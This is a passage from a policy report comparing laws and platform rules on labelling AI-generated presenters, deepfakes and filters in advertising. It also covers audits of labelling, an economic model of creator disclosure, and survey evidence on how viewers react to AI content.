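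The labelling duty has applied since 2 August 2026. A later amendment gave providers of generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, but it did not postpone the duty to add visible labels. Deployers don't have to label deep fakes made before August, so feeds will contain lawful unlabelled ones for years. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

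The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) introduced a voluntary code with practical steps for meeting these duties. If the Commission finds such a code adequate, companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply. Other companies must show compliance another way and can expect more questions from regulators.

### New York and California

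The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) requires a business that makes an advertisement for its goods or services to "conspicuously disclose" any synthetic performer in it. The act defines a "synthetic performer" as a digital creation, made or modified by generative AI or another software algorithm, that is intended to look like a human performer who is "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer". As Croke Fairchild's *Client Alert* (2026) points out, the performer's presence triggers the duty even if the advertisement misleads nobody.

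The governor signed the law on 11 December 2025, according to Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026), and it took effect on 9 June 2026. It doesn't specify the label's wording, size or position. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. A large brand could easily save more than that by not hiring an actor, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent. McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law* says the law gives individuals no express right to sue, which probably leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general.

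The law exempts audio advertisements and those that use AI only to translate a human performer's speech. It also exempts advertisements for films, games and similar works if the synthetic performer appears in the same way in the work itself. Broadcasters, newspapers and streaming services are not liable for advertisements they only carry. The disclosure requirement applies only if the advertiser has "actual knowledge" of the synthetic performer, so a shop that buys a stock clip without realising that the customer shown in it is AI-generated does not violate it.

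California followed with SB 1050, which became law on 16 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 1050* (2026). California laws normally take effect on the following 1 January, so this one should apply to advertisers from the start of 2027.

California's definition of a synthetic performer resembles New York's but includes voices. Jablon and Malouf (2026) explain in *New York Started It. California Looks To Be Next* that the figure must create a "realistic impression" of a human performance, which excludes a stylised android. The law applies only if the performer appears "prominently", meaning that it either appears in the foreground while demonstrating or illustrating the product, or delivers the narration or sales message. An AI-generated passer-by in the background of a car advertisement would need no label in California, but might need one in New York.

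California's law, unlike New York's, includes suggested wording for advertisers, who can write "this performance features a synthetic performer" or "no human performer is depicted". The second version would tell viewers more than "altered or synthetic" does, because it rules out a real woman with an altered face.

Violations of SB 1050 fall under California's existing laws on false advertising and unfair competition. Public prosecutors can seek court orders and civil penalties of up to $2,500, according to *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the June version of the bill. People who have lost money can sue to get it back. Broadcasters and platforms must stop showing an advertisement once they receive a court order finding that it breaks the law.

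Two other California laws are easy to confuse with SB 1050, but neither contains its wording about performers. The AI Transparency Act requires the makers of AI generators to embed hidden information in their output. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026), a 2026 amendment extended the act to generators with fewer than a million monthly users and shifted its focus further from visible labels to embedded ones. The other law, SB 1111, gives people remedies when others use "digital replicas" (realistic computer-generated copies) of their face or voice without permission.

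These laws leave out avatars of consenting people. For example, if a dentist advertised implants using an avatar of herself, neither SB 1050 nor SB 1111 would require a label. The avatar is not a synthetic performer because she is recognisable, and it does not misuse her likeness because she agreed to it. The same advertisement would need a label if the dentist were invented. A separate bill on health advertisements covered both digital replicas and synthetic performers, but a committee held it back in August 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1146* (2026).

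It is less clear whether an advertisement needs a label when its avatar is copied from an unknown actor. The actor's friends would recognise him, but almost no viewers would. The advertisement needs no label in either state if the test is whether anyone could identify him, but it needs one if the test is whether ordinary viewers could.

### China and India

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content have been in force since 1 September 2025. They require AI services to add hidden metadata to the content they generate. If the content could confuse or mislead the public, the services must also add a visible label. On a video, the visible label goes on the opening frame and near the player. Anyone who posts AI-generated content must declare it and use the platform's labelling tool.

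Platforms must check each file's metadata and choose between three notices, which show viewers roughly how strong the evidence is. They must label content as AI-generated if the metadata shows that it is, as possibly AI-generated if only the uploader has declared it, and as suspected AI-generated if the platform has found only other traces of AI.

The duty to add a visible label builds on China's earlier rules on "deep synthesis". These list face generation, face swapping and face manipulation, along with editing that significantly changes a person's identifying features. A generated face counts whether or not it depicts a real person, so the rules cover invented presenters and most digital humans. An ordinary beauty filter leaves the person recognisable and probably falls outside the rules. A service may supply a file without a visible label if the user requests it and accepts responsibility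 for labelling it. The labelling measures set no fines, so regulators rely on penalties in other laws.

In October 2025, India's government proposed requiring labels on AI-generated content to cover at least 10% of a picture or the first 10% of an audio clip. On a vertical phone video, a full-width label would have taken up at least a tenth of the height.

India's final rules, in force since 20 February 2026, dropped the draft's percentage requirement and require a prominent label and embedded metadata. They apply to content that looks real and shows a person or event that viewers probably couldn't tell from a real one. The person doesn't have to exist, so the rules avoid the EU's difficulty with invented presenters. Routine editing in good faith is exempt if it doesn't materially change the meaning. Large platforms must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and use technical tools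 to check the answer. A platform that fails to do this risks losing its legal protection against liability for what users post.

### Retouched people in Norway and France

Since July 2022, Norway has required a standard label on advertisements in which retouching has changed the shape, size or skin of a person's body. The duty applies to influencers as well as companies, whether they use AI, an app's filter or an ordinary photo editor. Norway's consumer authority can impose fines. Because the rule is about changes to a real person's body, its wording doesn't clearly cover an invented presenter.

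France's 2023 influencer law, as passed, required separate labels for altered and AI-generated people in paid promotions. The label was *images retouchées* (retouched images) if software had slimmed or thickened a figure or changed a face, and *images virtuelles* (virtual images) if AI had produced the face or figure. These labels gave viewers a better idea of what to disbelieve than "altered or synthetic" does, although "virtual" could still mean either an invented person or a copy of a real one.

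The French government revised the law in November 2024 to align it with EU rules, so the 2023 wording is not a reliable guide to what an influencer must write today.

### The five cases compared

The table applies these rules to the five cases from the beginning, assuming each video is a paid promotion by a professional. "No" means only that the rule requires no label. A deepfake of a celebrity may still be unlawful for other reasons.

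| Rule | Invented presenter | Consenting creator's avatar | Deepfake of a real person | Beauty filter | Automatic retouching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act | Yes, on the Commission's reading | Yes | Yes | Only if the change could mislead | Usually no |
| China, 2025 measures | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it significantly changes identifying features | Probably no |
| India, 2026 rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it materially misleads | Probably no |
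| New York | Yes, if the advertiser knows | No | No | No, if the person is recognisable | No |
| California, SB 1050 | Yes, if prominent | No | No | No, if the person is recognisable | No |
| Norway | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, if it changes body shape, size or skin | Unclear |
| France, as passed in 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it changes the face or figure | Unclear |

New York and California cover a performer only if nobody can identify her as a real person. Under a literal reading of the EU law, almost the opposite would be true, and she would be covered only if she resembled a real person. A company that advertised worldwide with one invented presenter and one avatar of its founder would need to label only the invented presenter in New York. In the EU, it would need to label both on the Commission's reading.

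The two American laws also do not apply to an invented presenter who isn't selling anything, such as a lecturer explaining food hygiene or a newsreader delivering a bulletin, even if viewers take the presenter for a real person. The EU's disclosure rules do not apply if a hobbyist made the presenter for fun.

Disclosure laws cover beauty filters less often than AI-generated faces. Because a filtered influencer is still recognisable, the New York and California laws don't require a label, even in an advertisement for skin cream, where the filter could be the main thing that misleads buyers. General laws against false advertising may still apply, but someone has to show that the advertisement was misleading. Norway's rule and France's original rule cover filters directly, but only in advertising. None of these laws clearly requires a label on a filtered video that someone posts for friends,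 or on an unpaid video by a creator who always uses the same face-smoothing filter.

Disclosure laws cover almost no automatic retouching. Creators can't disclose a change they don't know about. Under EU law, a platform that retouches videos is doing more than distributing them, so it couldn't rely on the exemption for distributors. But if it only removes noise and sharpens the picture, the change probably counts as standard editing, even if some viewers mistake the speaker for an AI-generated person.

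### The case for mandatory labels

Supporters of these laws argue that viewers are entitled to know whom they are watching, whatever effect it has on them. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, argues in *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers* (2026) that Californians should know when "the person selling them something isn't a person at all". According to the law firm MSK, the New York bill's stated justification was the broader claim that unlabelled synthetic performers "undermine one's ability to accurately distill fact from fiction".

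The detection experiments strengthen this argument. Viewers often can't recognise synthetic people, so those who dislike them need to be told in order to choose whether to watch.

Voluntary labels are unlikely to be enough if they put customers off, because an advertiser who discloses that a presenter is invented can then lose business to a competitor who hides it. A legal duty to label removes this advantage if regulators enforce it. The duty mainly affects businesses that regulators can trace and fine, and that have a reputation to protect. It won't do much about anonymous fraudsters, who are already breaking more serious laws.

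A rule based on whether the performer is real is also easier to apply than one based on whether viewers are deceived. An advertising agency knows whether it generated the woman in its video, but can only guess how many viewers the video will mislead and whether that will affect what they buy. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 1050 takes a narrower approach* describes the California bill as extending existing law by making failure to reveal that a performer isn't real a specific kind of misleading omission.

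Many supporters also want to protect actors' jobs. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA sponsored the California bill, and the committee's analysis opens with Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" that has appeared in several advertisements. The bill lets an advertiser replace every actor with AI as long as it adds a label, though the bill's author, Senator Angelique Ashby, described it as "disallowing AI to replace real people".

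A label protects actors only if it puts off viewers or embarrasses advertisers. If viewers read the label and don't mind, they are better informed but the actors gain nothing. If the label makes viewers distrust accurate advice, the actors may gain while the viewers end up worse off. Lawmakers who want to protect both groups may therefore find that no single label is best for both.

### Too many labels

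TechNet's *Floor Alert* (2026), from a coalition led by a technology trade group, objects that California's law requires labels on advertisements "that deceive no one". In comments on the June version, the coalition cited blurry AI-generated figures in the background and a synthetic hand modelling a product accurately. It argued that labelling such images would teach people to ignore the labels, even when they matter.

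Legislators later limited the labeling requirement to performers who appear "prominently". TechNet considered the definition of that term far too broad because it includes a figure who merely illustrates or reacts to the sales message. It wanted a label only where the performer was likely to deceive a reasonable consumer about something important in the product.

A law could require labels on all advertisements with synthetic performers, or only on those with false testimonials. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 advertisements feature a synthetic performer, and that 10 of those contain a false testimonial, such as an invented woman claiming that a cream cleared her skin. If all 100 carry a label, only one label in ten marks a false testimonial, and viewers may well stop reading them. If only the 10 carry a label, every label marks a false testimonial, but 90 of the 990 unlabelled advertisements,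 or about 9%, still feature someone who doesn't exist. Viewers may assume from the missing label that the person is real.

The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as deception. TechNet's position is that a false belief matters only if it concerns the product, so an invented presenter who correctly lists a kettle's features does no harm. Newsom's is that viewers have a right to know she isn't real, even if the kettle is exactly as described. Experiments can show how quickly people start to ignore labels, but they can't establish whether being wrong about the presenter matters in itself.

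Lawmakers could partly meet both concerns with two labels. A small, neutral notice could identify every synthetic performer, and a more prominent one could tell viewers that a testimonial doesn't come from a customer. An advertiser that knowingly uses an invented testimonial would still be breaking ordinary advertising law, so the labels would help mainly in borderline cases, such as an actor's avatar reading out a real customer's review.

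### Costs to honest users

A label takes up space and time in an advertisement. An early version of the California bill required a 55-character text close to the performer. Legislators relaxed this requirement, and "no human performer is depicted" takes only 30 characters, or about two seconds of speech. Two seconds is a third of a six-second radio advertisement but a small part of a 30-second one.

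TechNet wanted California to exempt audio, as New York does, arguing that the concern about synthetic performers is weakest there. But the people Ivory and colleagues tested were worse at judging voices than faces, so listeners seem to need more help than viewers in telling whether a real person is in an advertisement, even if they may care less.

Lawsuits could cost businesses far more than the labels. TechNet argues that businesses will be sued over whether a label was "clear and conspicuous", without first getting a chance to correct the advertisement, and that small advertisers and local broadcasters will suffer most. The coalition also warned in earlier comments that penalties could apply to each showing of an advertisement. At the full $2,500 per showing, 10,000 showings would lead to $25 million in penalties. It asked for a cap of $25,000 and 30 days to fix mistakes.

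The committee's analysis makes this outcome look less likely. The committee notes that private plaintiffs must have lost money to sue and can't collect civil penalties, and it expects public prosecutors to bring almost all the cases. Even so, a 30-day correction period for a first, unintentional mistake would do little to weaken the law. It would weaken the law more for advertisements that run only a week, because an advertiser could leave out the label and finish the campaign without ever facing a penalty.

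Some people use AI because they would otherwise struggle to communicate. The EU guidelines don't require a machine-readable mark on customised synthetic voices for people with disabilities if the voice only conveys the person's own words. California's June version exempted translation of a human performer's speech, and the coalition asked legislators to also exempt accessibility features such as sign-language overlays. An exemption for these features is easier to justify than a general one for harmless advertisements, because a warning about a synthetic signer could distract deaf viewers from the message without adding useful information about the product.

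### Compelled speech

In the United States, a law that forces people to publish a statement can violate the constitutional right to free speech. The advertising industry argued that SB 1050 "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech", as MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026) reports.

American courts give governments more freedom to regulate advertisements than political or artistic speech. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a state to require factual, uncontroversial information in advertising if the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. The label "No human performer is depicted" is factual and short. The California statute describes its label as "necessary to prevent deceptive or misleading advertising practices", apparently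 to meet this test.

The objection is stronger when the label doesn't prevent any obvious deception, as with a synthetic hand that shows a ring accurately. Protecting actors' jobs would also be a weaker justification than preventing deception, because *Zauderer* concerned misleading advertisements. If California had adopted TechNet's narrower rule, its law would probably be easier to defend in court, but more viewers would be mistaken about who was speaking.

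A required label's size can matter legally, as well as its wording. In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a different California law, on election deepfakes, partly because the label it required would have filled the whole screen of a parody video. That case concerned political speech, which has stronger protection than advertising. But a label too large to miss is also more likely to crowd out the speaker's message, so laws that require the most noticeable labels may be the hardest to defend in court.

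## Platform labels and how often they are applied

Disclosure laws mostly apply to the people who make and publish videos, but viewers usually depend on the platform to show them a label. If a small shop generates a video of an invented woman demonstrating a product and posts it on YouTube and TikTok, each platform might label it because the AI tool marked the file as AI-generated, the shop disclosed that it used AI, or the platform's own software detected it. Any of these methods can fail, and even when a video is labelled, the label may appear where few viewers look.

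### From the generator to the screen

Many generators record the use of AI in the file's metadata under the C2PA standard. A platform can use this record only if it reads the same standard, as The Business of Fashion noted in 2024, when TikTok began to label videos from other companies' generators. TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) warns that such labels may disappear when someone edits a video elsewhere or uploads it again. For example, a shop can accidentally remove the record by adding captions in a program that discards the metadata, and the platform then never receives it.

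TikTok said in November 2025 that it would add an invisible watermark, which is harder to remove, to videos made with its own AI tools and to uploads that still carried C2PA metadata. But only TikTok can read this watermark, so it can't help YouTube, and it doesn't help with videos that lost their metadata before the upload. In November 2026, TikTok launched a checking tool for all users. According to *TikTok Launches AI Detection Tools for 2027 Elections* (Chen, 2026), the tool covers only content made in apps owned by TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance. A viewer couldn't use it to find out that the kettle woman was AI-generated if the shop had made her with another company's generator.

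The shop's own declaration doesn't depend on metadata. On YouTube, the owner answers Yes or No to a question about "AI use", and even an honest owner might get it wrong. The examples in YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* include a public figure's faked confession to a theft and a faked tennis match between real players, but no invented presenter. Someone skimming them could easily miss that an invented presenter also needs a label, because she is part of a realistic scene that never took place.

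If the shop doesn't answer, YouTube's software may add the label. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) announced that from May 2026 the company would automatically label videos in which it detected "significant photorealistic AI use". The announcement gave no error rates. In the DF26 experiment, detection programs did badly on generators unlike those they were trained on, so videos from new generators may go undetected for a while.

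Creators can usually remove an automatic label by answering No, but not if they used YouTube's own AI tools, the file contains C2PA metadata, or a human reviewer applied the label. Allowing removal lets creators correct a label on real footage, but it also helps a deceiver who has stripped out the metadata and is willing to risk a manual review.

As a hypothetical example of how these failures combine, suppose that 40% of uploaders declare their AI videos, metadata survives in 30% of the files, and detection software catches half of the videos. If these chances are independent, all three methods miss 21% of AI videos (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5), and the other 79% get a label. But uploaders who want to deceive viewers won't declare their videos and will strip the metadata. Only the software can then catch these videos, so half of them get no label.

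### Real footage with an AI label

Platforms also put AI labels on pictures of real people. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, introduced a "Made with AI" label in May 2024. Meta soon applied it to genuine photographs that people had retouched with tools such as Adobe's Generative Fill, according to Rijo. Photographers complained, and on 1 July Meta changed the wording to "AI info".

The new wording no longer implies that AI made the whole photograph. But viewers can't tell from it, or from "altered or synthetic", whether the person in the picture exists.

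YouTube's permanent labels raise a similar problem because they apply to videos made with Dream Screen, a tool that generates backgrounds for Shorts. A woman who films herself in front of a generated beach gets a label she can't remove, even though she is real, looks as shown and said the words.

Detection software also makes errors. As with viewers' own judgements, even a low false-alarm rate matters when most videos are real. If 5% of new videos were synthetic, and the software caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the real ones, almost one in five automatic labels would go on real videos. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce that to about one in 43, though the software might then miss more synthetic videos.

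### What the platforms require

The rules differ more for advertisements than for ordinary videos:

| Platform | What uploaders must declare | What can happen if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Realistic content that AI generated or meaningfully altered | YouTube adds a label; repeat offenders can lose videos or their share of advertising income |
| TikTok | Realistic-looking people or scenes that AI generated or significantly edited | TikTok adds a label, limits the video's reach or removes it |
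| Meta, political and social-issue ads | Realistic invented people or events, real people shown doing what they didn't do, and altered real footage | Meta rejects the ad and can penalise repeat offenders |
| Google ads | In election ads, altered content that matters to the ad's claims; in other ads, whatever local law requires | Advertisers remain responsible for complying with local law |

The TikTok row draws on *TikTok AI disclosure policy* (Rodrigue, 2026), a guide from the social media software company Hootsuite, and the Meta row on Browser Media's *AI disclosure in ads*. Meta's rule for political advertisements explicitly covers a realistic person who doesn't exist, a case the wording of the EU's AI Act leaves open. The rule wouldn't cover the kettle woman, because she isn't discussing politics. Since February 2025, Meta has also labelled advertisements made or heavily edited with its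 own AI tools, but the shop used a different company's generator.

Unlike YouTube's current rule, TikTok's covers editing done without AI if the result shows people saying or doing something they didn't, or makes them unrecognisable. Until at least April 2026, YouTube's *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content* also required creators to declare realistic alterations made with any editing tool. YouTube's newer rule mentions only AI, so as worded, it doesn't require creators to declare deceptive edits made without AI.

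TikTok also prohibits some videos even if they carry a label. *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content* says the company bans AI-generated likenesses of private adults without their permission and false endorsements by public figures. A deepfake of a film star recommending a skin cream would break the second rule, even with a clear label.

Most beauty filters don't need a label. YouTube explicitly exempts them, along with sharpening and upscaling, so retouching like that applied to Shorts in 2025 wouldn't need to be declared either. If a filtered video does get a label, it appears in the description rather than beside the picture, according to YouTube's *AI*. TikTok exempts everyday filters, such as those that add make-up. Neither platform has a clear rule for a filter that makes someone look ten years younger but still recognisable. YouTube's exemption covers edits that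 don't mislead viewers "about what actually happened", so a creator might have to declare a strong filter in a video about night cream. EU law would probably require her to declare it too.

YouTube also doesn't require creators to disclose a clone of their own voice. A creator could have software read a script in her voice over real holiday footage without telling viewers that she never spoke the words. TikTok's rule, as Rodrigue describes it, covers AI audio that mimics a real person's voice, apparently including the creator's own.

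Where a platform puts its label matters as much as its rule on when to apply one. Before May 2026, YouTube put most labels in the expanded description, which viewers had to open. It used a more prominent label, on the video player, only for sensitive subjects such as health, elections and finance. YouTube now puts labels beside or over the picture for all realistic AI content. TikTok puts its label below the caption.

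Labels on Google's advertisements take more effort to find. According to Google's *AI Transparency in ads*, viewers have to open the three-dot menu and choose "How this ad was made", which appears only if the advertisement contains AI material. Few people are likely to open the menu unless they already suspect something. Google's *Updates to AI labeling requirements (July 2026)* (2026) also introduced an option for advertisers to put a label inside the picture or video. Google warns that using its label setting doesn't guarantee that an advertisement complies with the law.

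### Audits of labelling

TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos by November 2025 and more than 3 billion pieces of content by July 2026, according to C2PA (2026), the coalition behind the metadata standard. Labels are therefore common, but the share of AI videos that get one is unknown because nobody has counted the AI videos without labels.

Kuipers's (2025) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*, came closer to measuring this. Kuipers collected more than 12,000 TikTok videos and YouTube Shorts with AI-related hashtags, then checked a sample by hand against each platform's rules.

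Many TikTok videos lacked a label they should have had. Creators had applied most of the labels that did appear, and Kuipers found very few that seemed to come from TikTok itself. YouTube labelled Shorts more often, but frequently labelled videos that its rules exempted. Most of those labels were in the expanded description, where few viewers would see them.

The hashtags limit what the thesis can show. Someone who tags a video as AI art isn't hiding the use of AI, and viewers may learn of it from the hashtag even without a label. People who pass off invented presenters as real have good reason to avoid such tags, so their videos probably carry labels less often than the ones Kuipers studied. She also finished the thesis in June 2025, almost a year before YouTube moved its labels and began to apply them automatically.

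*Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a more recent audit of advertisements by Resemble AI, a company that sells software for detecting synthetic media. In September 2026, Resemble searched Meta's public ad archive for the names of 509 companies and collected 37,768 images and videos. Its own product, Resemble Detect, gave a verdict of "Fake" for 3,379 files (8.9%), which Resemble counted as AI. The ad's text mentioned AI in only two of these cases.

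It would be a mistake to conclude that advertisers broke the rules in the other 3,377 cases:

- Resemble looked for disclosure in the advertisement's text. On that test, a notice inside the picture or an "AI info" label added by Meta wouldn't count.
- Many of the files didn't need a label. Resemble classified 3,216 of them by content and style, and found that 46% showed a person and 70% were photoreal, meaning that they could pass for a real photograph or video. At least 16% must have been both, so somewhere between about 500 and 1,500 files were photoreal and showed a person. Some of those people may have been real.
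- Resemble could not establish where most of the advertisements had run, because Meta removes commercial advertisements from the archive once they stop running in the United States. Whether New York's law or the EU's applied is therefore unknown for most of them.
- Some verdicts may be wrong. If Detect flagged 2% of the files that contained no AI and missed nothing, about 700 of the 3,379 would be mistakes.

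Resemble describes its rates as "a floor", because it didn't check the sound in the main collection. In a separate set of advertisements for betting, prediction-market and cryptocurrency brands, Resemble detected 62 of the 142 fakes by sound alone. It probably missed some fakes in the main collection too, but 8.9% is a floor only if the missed fakes outnumber the false alarms. Resemble also has a commercial interest in a high figure, and its report ends with an advertisement for its detection software.

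The finding about disclosure is more reliable than the count of AI files because, even if half of the verdicts were wrong, almost none of the remaining advertisements mentioned AI in their text. Resemble also checked 971 files for metadata about their origin and found none, so outsiders could not have used it to identify AI-generated people in these advertisements. The generators may not have added any, or editing or Meta's processing may have removed it.

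In both audits, researchers had to judge which content was AI-made. Researchers could avoid this problem by uploading test videos they made themselves. They could post synthetic presenters, some with metadata and some without, alongside ordinary phone recordings, without declaring that they used AI. Counting the labels would show what share of the synthetic videos each platform labels and what share of the phone recordings it labels by mistake. Comparing the synthetic videos with and without metadata would show how much each platform depends on metadata.

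### Why creators stay silent

Creators may leave AI videos unlabelled because they would lose more by labelling them than by risking being caught. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models this choice mathematically. An AI video without a label is worth *v*. If the creator labels it, viewers value it at a fraction *f* of that. If the creator doesn't label it and the platform finds out, viewers apply the same discount and a further one, *k*, because they now distrust the creator. The platform can also impose a penalty, *p*.

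Suppose that a video would earn its creator $100 without a label, and that *f* and *k* are both 0.8. The possible outcomes are:

- The creator declares the AI and earns $80.
- The creator stays silent, escapes detection and earns $100.
- The creator stays silent, gets caught and earns $64 (100 × 0.8 × 0.8), before any penalty.

Silence thus gains $20 if it works and loses $16 if it doesn't. With a 50% chance of detection, it earns $82 on average, slightly more than honesty. The two choices are equal when the chance is 20/36, or about 56%, and above that it pays to declare. The general condition, which follows from the model's equations, is that disclosure pays when the chance of detection is greater than:

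(1 − f) / (1 − fk + p/v)

The platform's commission and the cost of making the video don't appear, because they are the same either way. The next table keeps *k* at 0.8 and shows how the required chance of detection changes:

| Value the video keeps with a label | Required chance, no penalty | Required chance, $20 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 21% | 11% |
| 80% | 56% | 36% |
| 50% | 83% | 63% |
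| 10% | 98% | 80% |

The case in the last row is like a false testimonial, which is worth little once viewers know that the customer doesn't exist. Moderate penalties and imperfect detection can be enough to persuade the shop with the kettle video to disclose that its presenter is AI-generated, but they won't persuade someone whose income depends on viewers believing that the person on screen is real. A platform could threaten to close the account, but this is less of a deterrent to a fraudster who can open another.

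Without the extra distrust, *k*, or a penalty, a creator who gets caught hiding AI is no worse off than one who declares it, so staying silent is the better choice whenever there is any chance of escaping detection. Viewers can only distrust a creator for hiding AI if they can tell who applied the label. TikTok's labels distinguish between a creator's declaration and TikTok's own detection, but Kuipers found that YouTube's didn't. A YouTube creator who waits for an automatic label may therefore look no worse than one who declared the AI at once. YouTube reserves its penalties for creators who "consistently" fail to disclose, so the first few attempts may go unpunished.

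The model also assumes that creators know how much a label would harm them. EMARKETER's *AI in ads isn't the problem for most consumers* describes a test by the research company MediaScience, in which labels on video advertisements did not significantly reduce how much 900 Americans liked them. If that holds generally, *f* is close to 1 for ordinary advertisements, and the model predicts that advertisers will declare AI even when detection is unlikely. The near-absence of disclosure that Resemble found would then need another explanation. Advertisers may expect a larger loss than they would suffer, or they may not think they have anything to declare. In Advertiser Perceptions' *January 2026 Omnibus* (2026), a survey of 303 advertisers and agencies, only 17% said that advertisers should disclose AI every time. Even for AI-generated people and voices, only 40% picked disclosure as especially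 important.

Platforms could raise the chance of detection, but they may not profit from doing so. In Wu and colleagues' model, a platform earns commission on each video, so it loses money when a label makes an AI video less popular. The platform's most profitable penalty is high while AI videos are poor, moderate as they improve, and zero once they are good enough to displace human-made ones. At that point, better detection lowers the platform's profit.

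This result depends on the model's assumptions that the platform faces no fines, that viewers who act on a false testimonial suffer no harm, and that people whose real videos the platform wrongly flags can correct the error at no cost. A platform that expected lawsuits, or expected viewers to leave after too many scams, would have more reason to look for undeclared AI.

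## Surveys and viewing records

Surveys and viewing records both provide evidence about whether AI videos drive viewers away. In surveys, many people say they are uncomfortable with AI-made content, or at least want to know when they are seeing it. Viewing records from one large Chinese platform show that people skip AI-made videos somewhat more often than comparable human-made ones, but still watch many of them. Economists call what people say they want their stated preference, and what their choices suggest they want their revealed preference. The two can differ because people misjudge what they will do, or because the surveys and viewing records measure different things.

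### "AI content" and artificial people

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (2025) includes a question about artificial presenters. The institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, surveyed 12,217 people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. It asked how comfortable they were with twelve news tasks "being done mostly by artificial intelligence with some human oversight". These are four of the answers:

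| Task | Share who were comfortable |
|---|---|
| Editing an article's spelling and grammar | 55% |
| Turning a written article into audio or video, or the reverse | 39% |
| Creating a realistic image if there is no real photograph | 26% |
| Creating an artificial presenter or author | 19% |

People were least comfortable with the artificial presenter or author. But an avatar reading out a newspaper article fits both the second row and the last, so 39% or 19% of people could be comfortable with the same video, depending on how a pollster describes it. The last row also covers an invented author's name on a written article, which involves no face or voice.

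Most respondents had little experience to go on, so many were judging an idea rather than something they had seen. Only 20% thought news organisations often or always created artificial presenters or authors, and 11% recalled coming across an AI video version of an article in the past week. In the experiments on teaching and dental advice, people who watched an avatar without being told what it was rated it about as highly as a filmed person.

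Survey questions about AI in general are even less relevant to synthetic people. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026), an American research institute, asked 5,119 US adults for the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, and only 7% named images or videos. In the same survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, but presumably few of them were thinking mainly of synthetic people.

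An earlier survey by Pew Research Center (2025) asked 5,023 US adults how they would react to seven situations involving AI, none of which included a synthetic face or presenter. In the closest one, a customer gets helpful answers in an online chat and later realises that the representative was a chatbot rather than a person. 53% said the discovery wouldn't change how they felt, and 41% said they would feel worse.

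The same respondents also imagined liking a local candidate's speech and then finding out that AI had written it, and 71% said they would think less of the candidate. A real candidate gave the speech, so nobody in this scenario was wrong about whether a person was there. People may expect sincerity from a politician but only a working answer from customer service. If so, a single figure for how people feel about AI content can't predict how they would feel about an avatar, because their reaction would depend on whether it was asking for their vote or helping them use a product.

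### Confidence in spotting AI

Surveys differ on whether most Americans think they can spot AI. Pew asked people how confident they were that they could tell whether "pictures, video and text" were made by AI or by people. 12% were extremely or very confident, 35% were somewhat confident, and 53% were not too or not at all confident.

The polling company Verasight got more confident answers. Its *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content* reports that 57% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that they could tell whether text, images or video came from AI. A few months later, its *Seven-in-ten Americans feel confident spotting AI-generated videos* put the figure at 71%. *Can You Identify AI Content?* (O'Rourke, 2026) summarises a survey by the technology site CNET, in which the figure was 44% among social media users.

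| Survey | What people had to tell apart or recognise | At least somewhat confident |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | AI-made and human-made pictures, video and text | 47% |
| Verasight, July to August 2025 | Whether AI generated text, images or video | 57% |
| Verasight, November 2025 | AI-generated videos | 71% |
| CNET, published by March 2026 | Real content and content that AI created or altered | 44% ("confident") |

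Verasight's two figures are 14 points apart, but Americans are unlikely to have become that much more confident in three months. The November question left out text, which people may find harder to judge. It also covered only recognising AI-generated videos "when you see them", so someone who suspects every video could truthfully say yes. Pew's question also covers mistaking real content for AI-generated content.

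The answer options differed too. In November, people could say they were "completely", "fairly", "somewhat", "slightly" or "not at all" confident. Verasight's headline figure would have been 87% if it had also counted "slightly" as confident, and 45% if it had counted only "completely" and "fairly".

These surveys are therefore little evidence of how well people can detect AI. "Somewhat confident" is a reasonable answer from someone who would get about 60% of videos right. In the experiment by Xue and colleagues, people's average estimate of their own score was almost exactly right. None of the four survey questions mentioned a person on screen, so some people may have been thinking of faces and others of impossible animals.

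### Wanting to know and looking for labels

In Pew's 2025 survey, 76% of respondents said it was extremely or very important to them to be able to tell AI-made pictures, video and text from human-made ones. This is some evidence that people want labels, but they might instead prefer a better detection tool, or want platforms to remove undeclared AI content.

According to O'Rourke, 30% of the social media users in CNET's survey looked for an AI label when checking a picture or video, while 60% looked for visual clues such as distorted hands or odd shadows. A quarter searched for the item elsewhere, 5% used a detection tool, and 25% did nothing. Looking for visual errors, the most common method, does little against a careful fraudster.

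These figures are self-reported and probably overstate what people do. Someone who once zoomed in on a strange hand can say they look for visual clues, even if they scroll past hundreds of other videos without checking. In the experiments where nobody mentioned fakes to viewers, they commented on fewer than half of the fakes.

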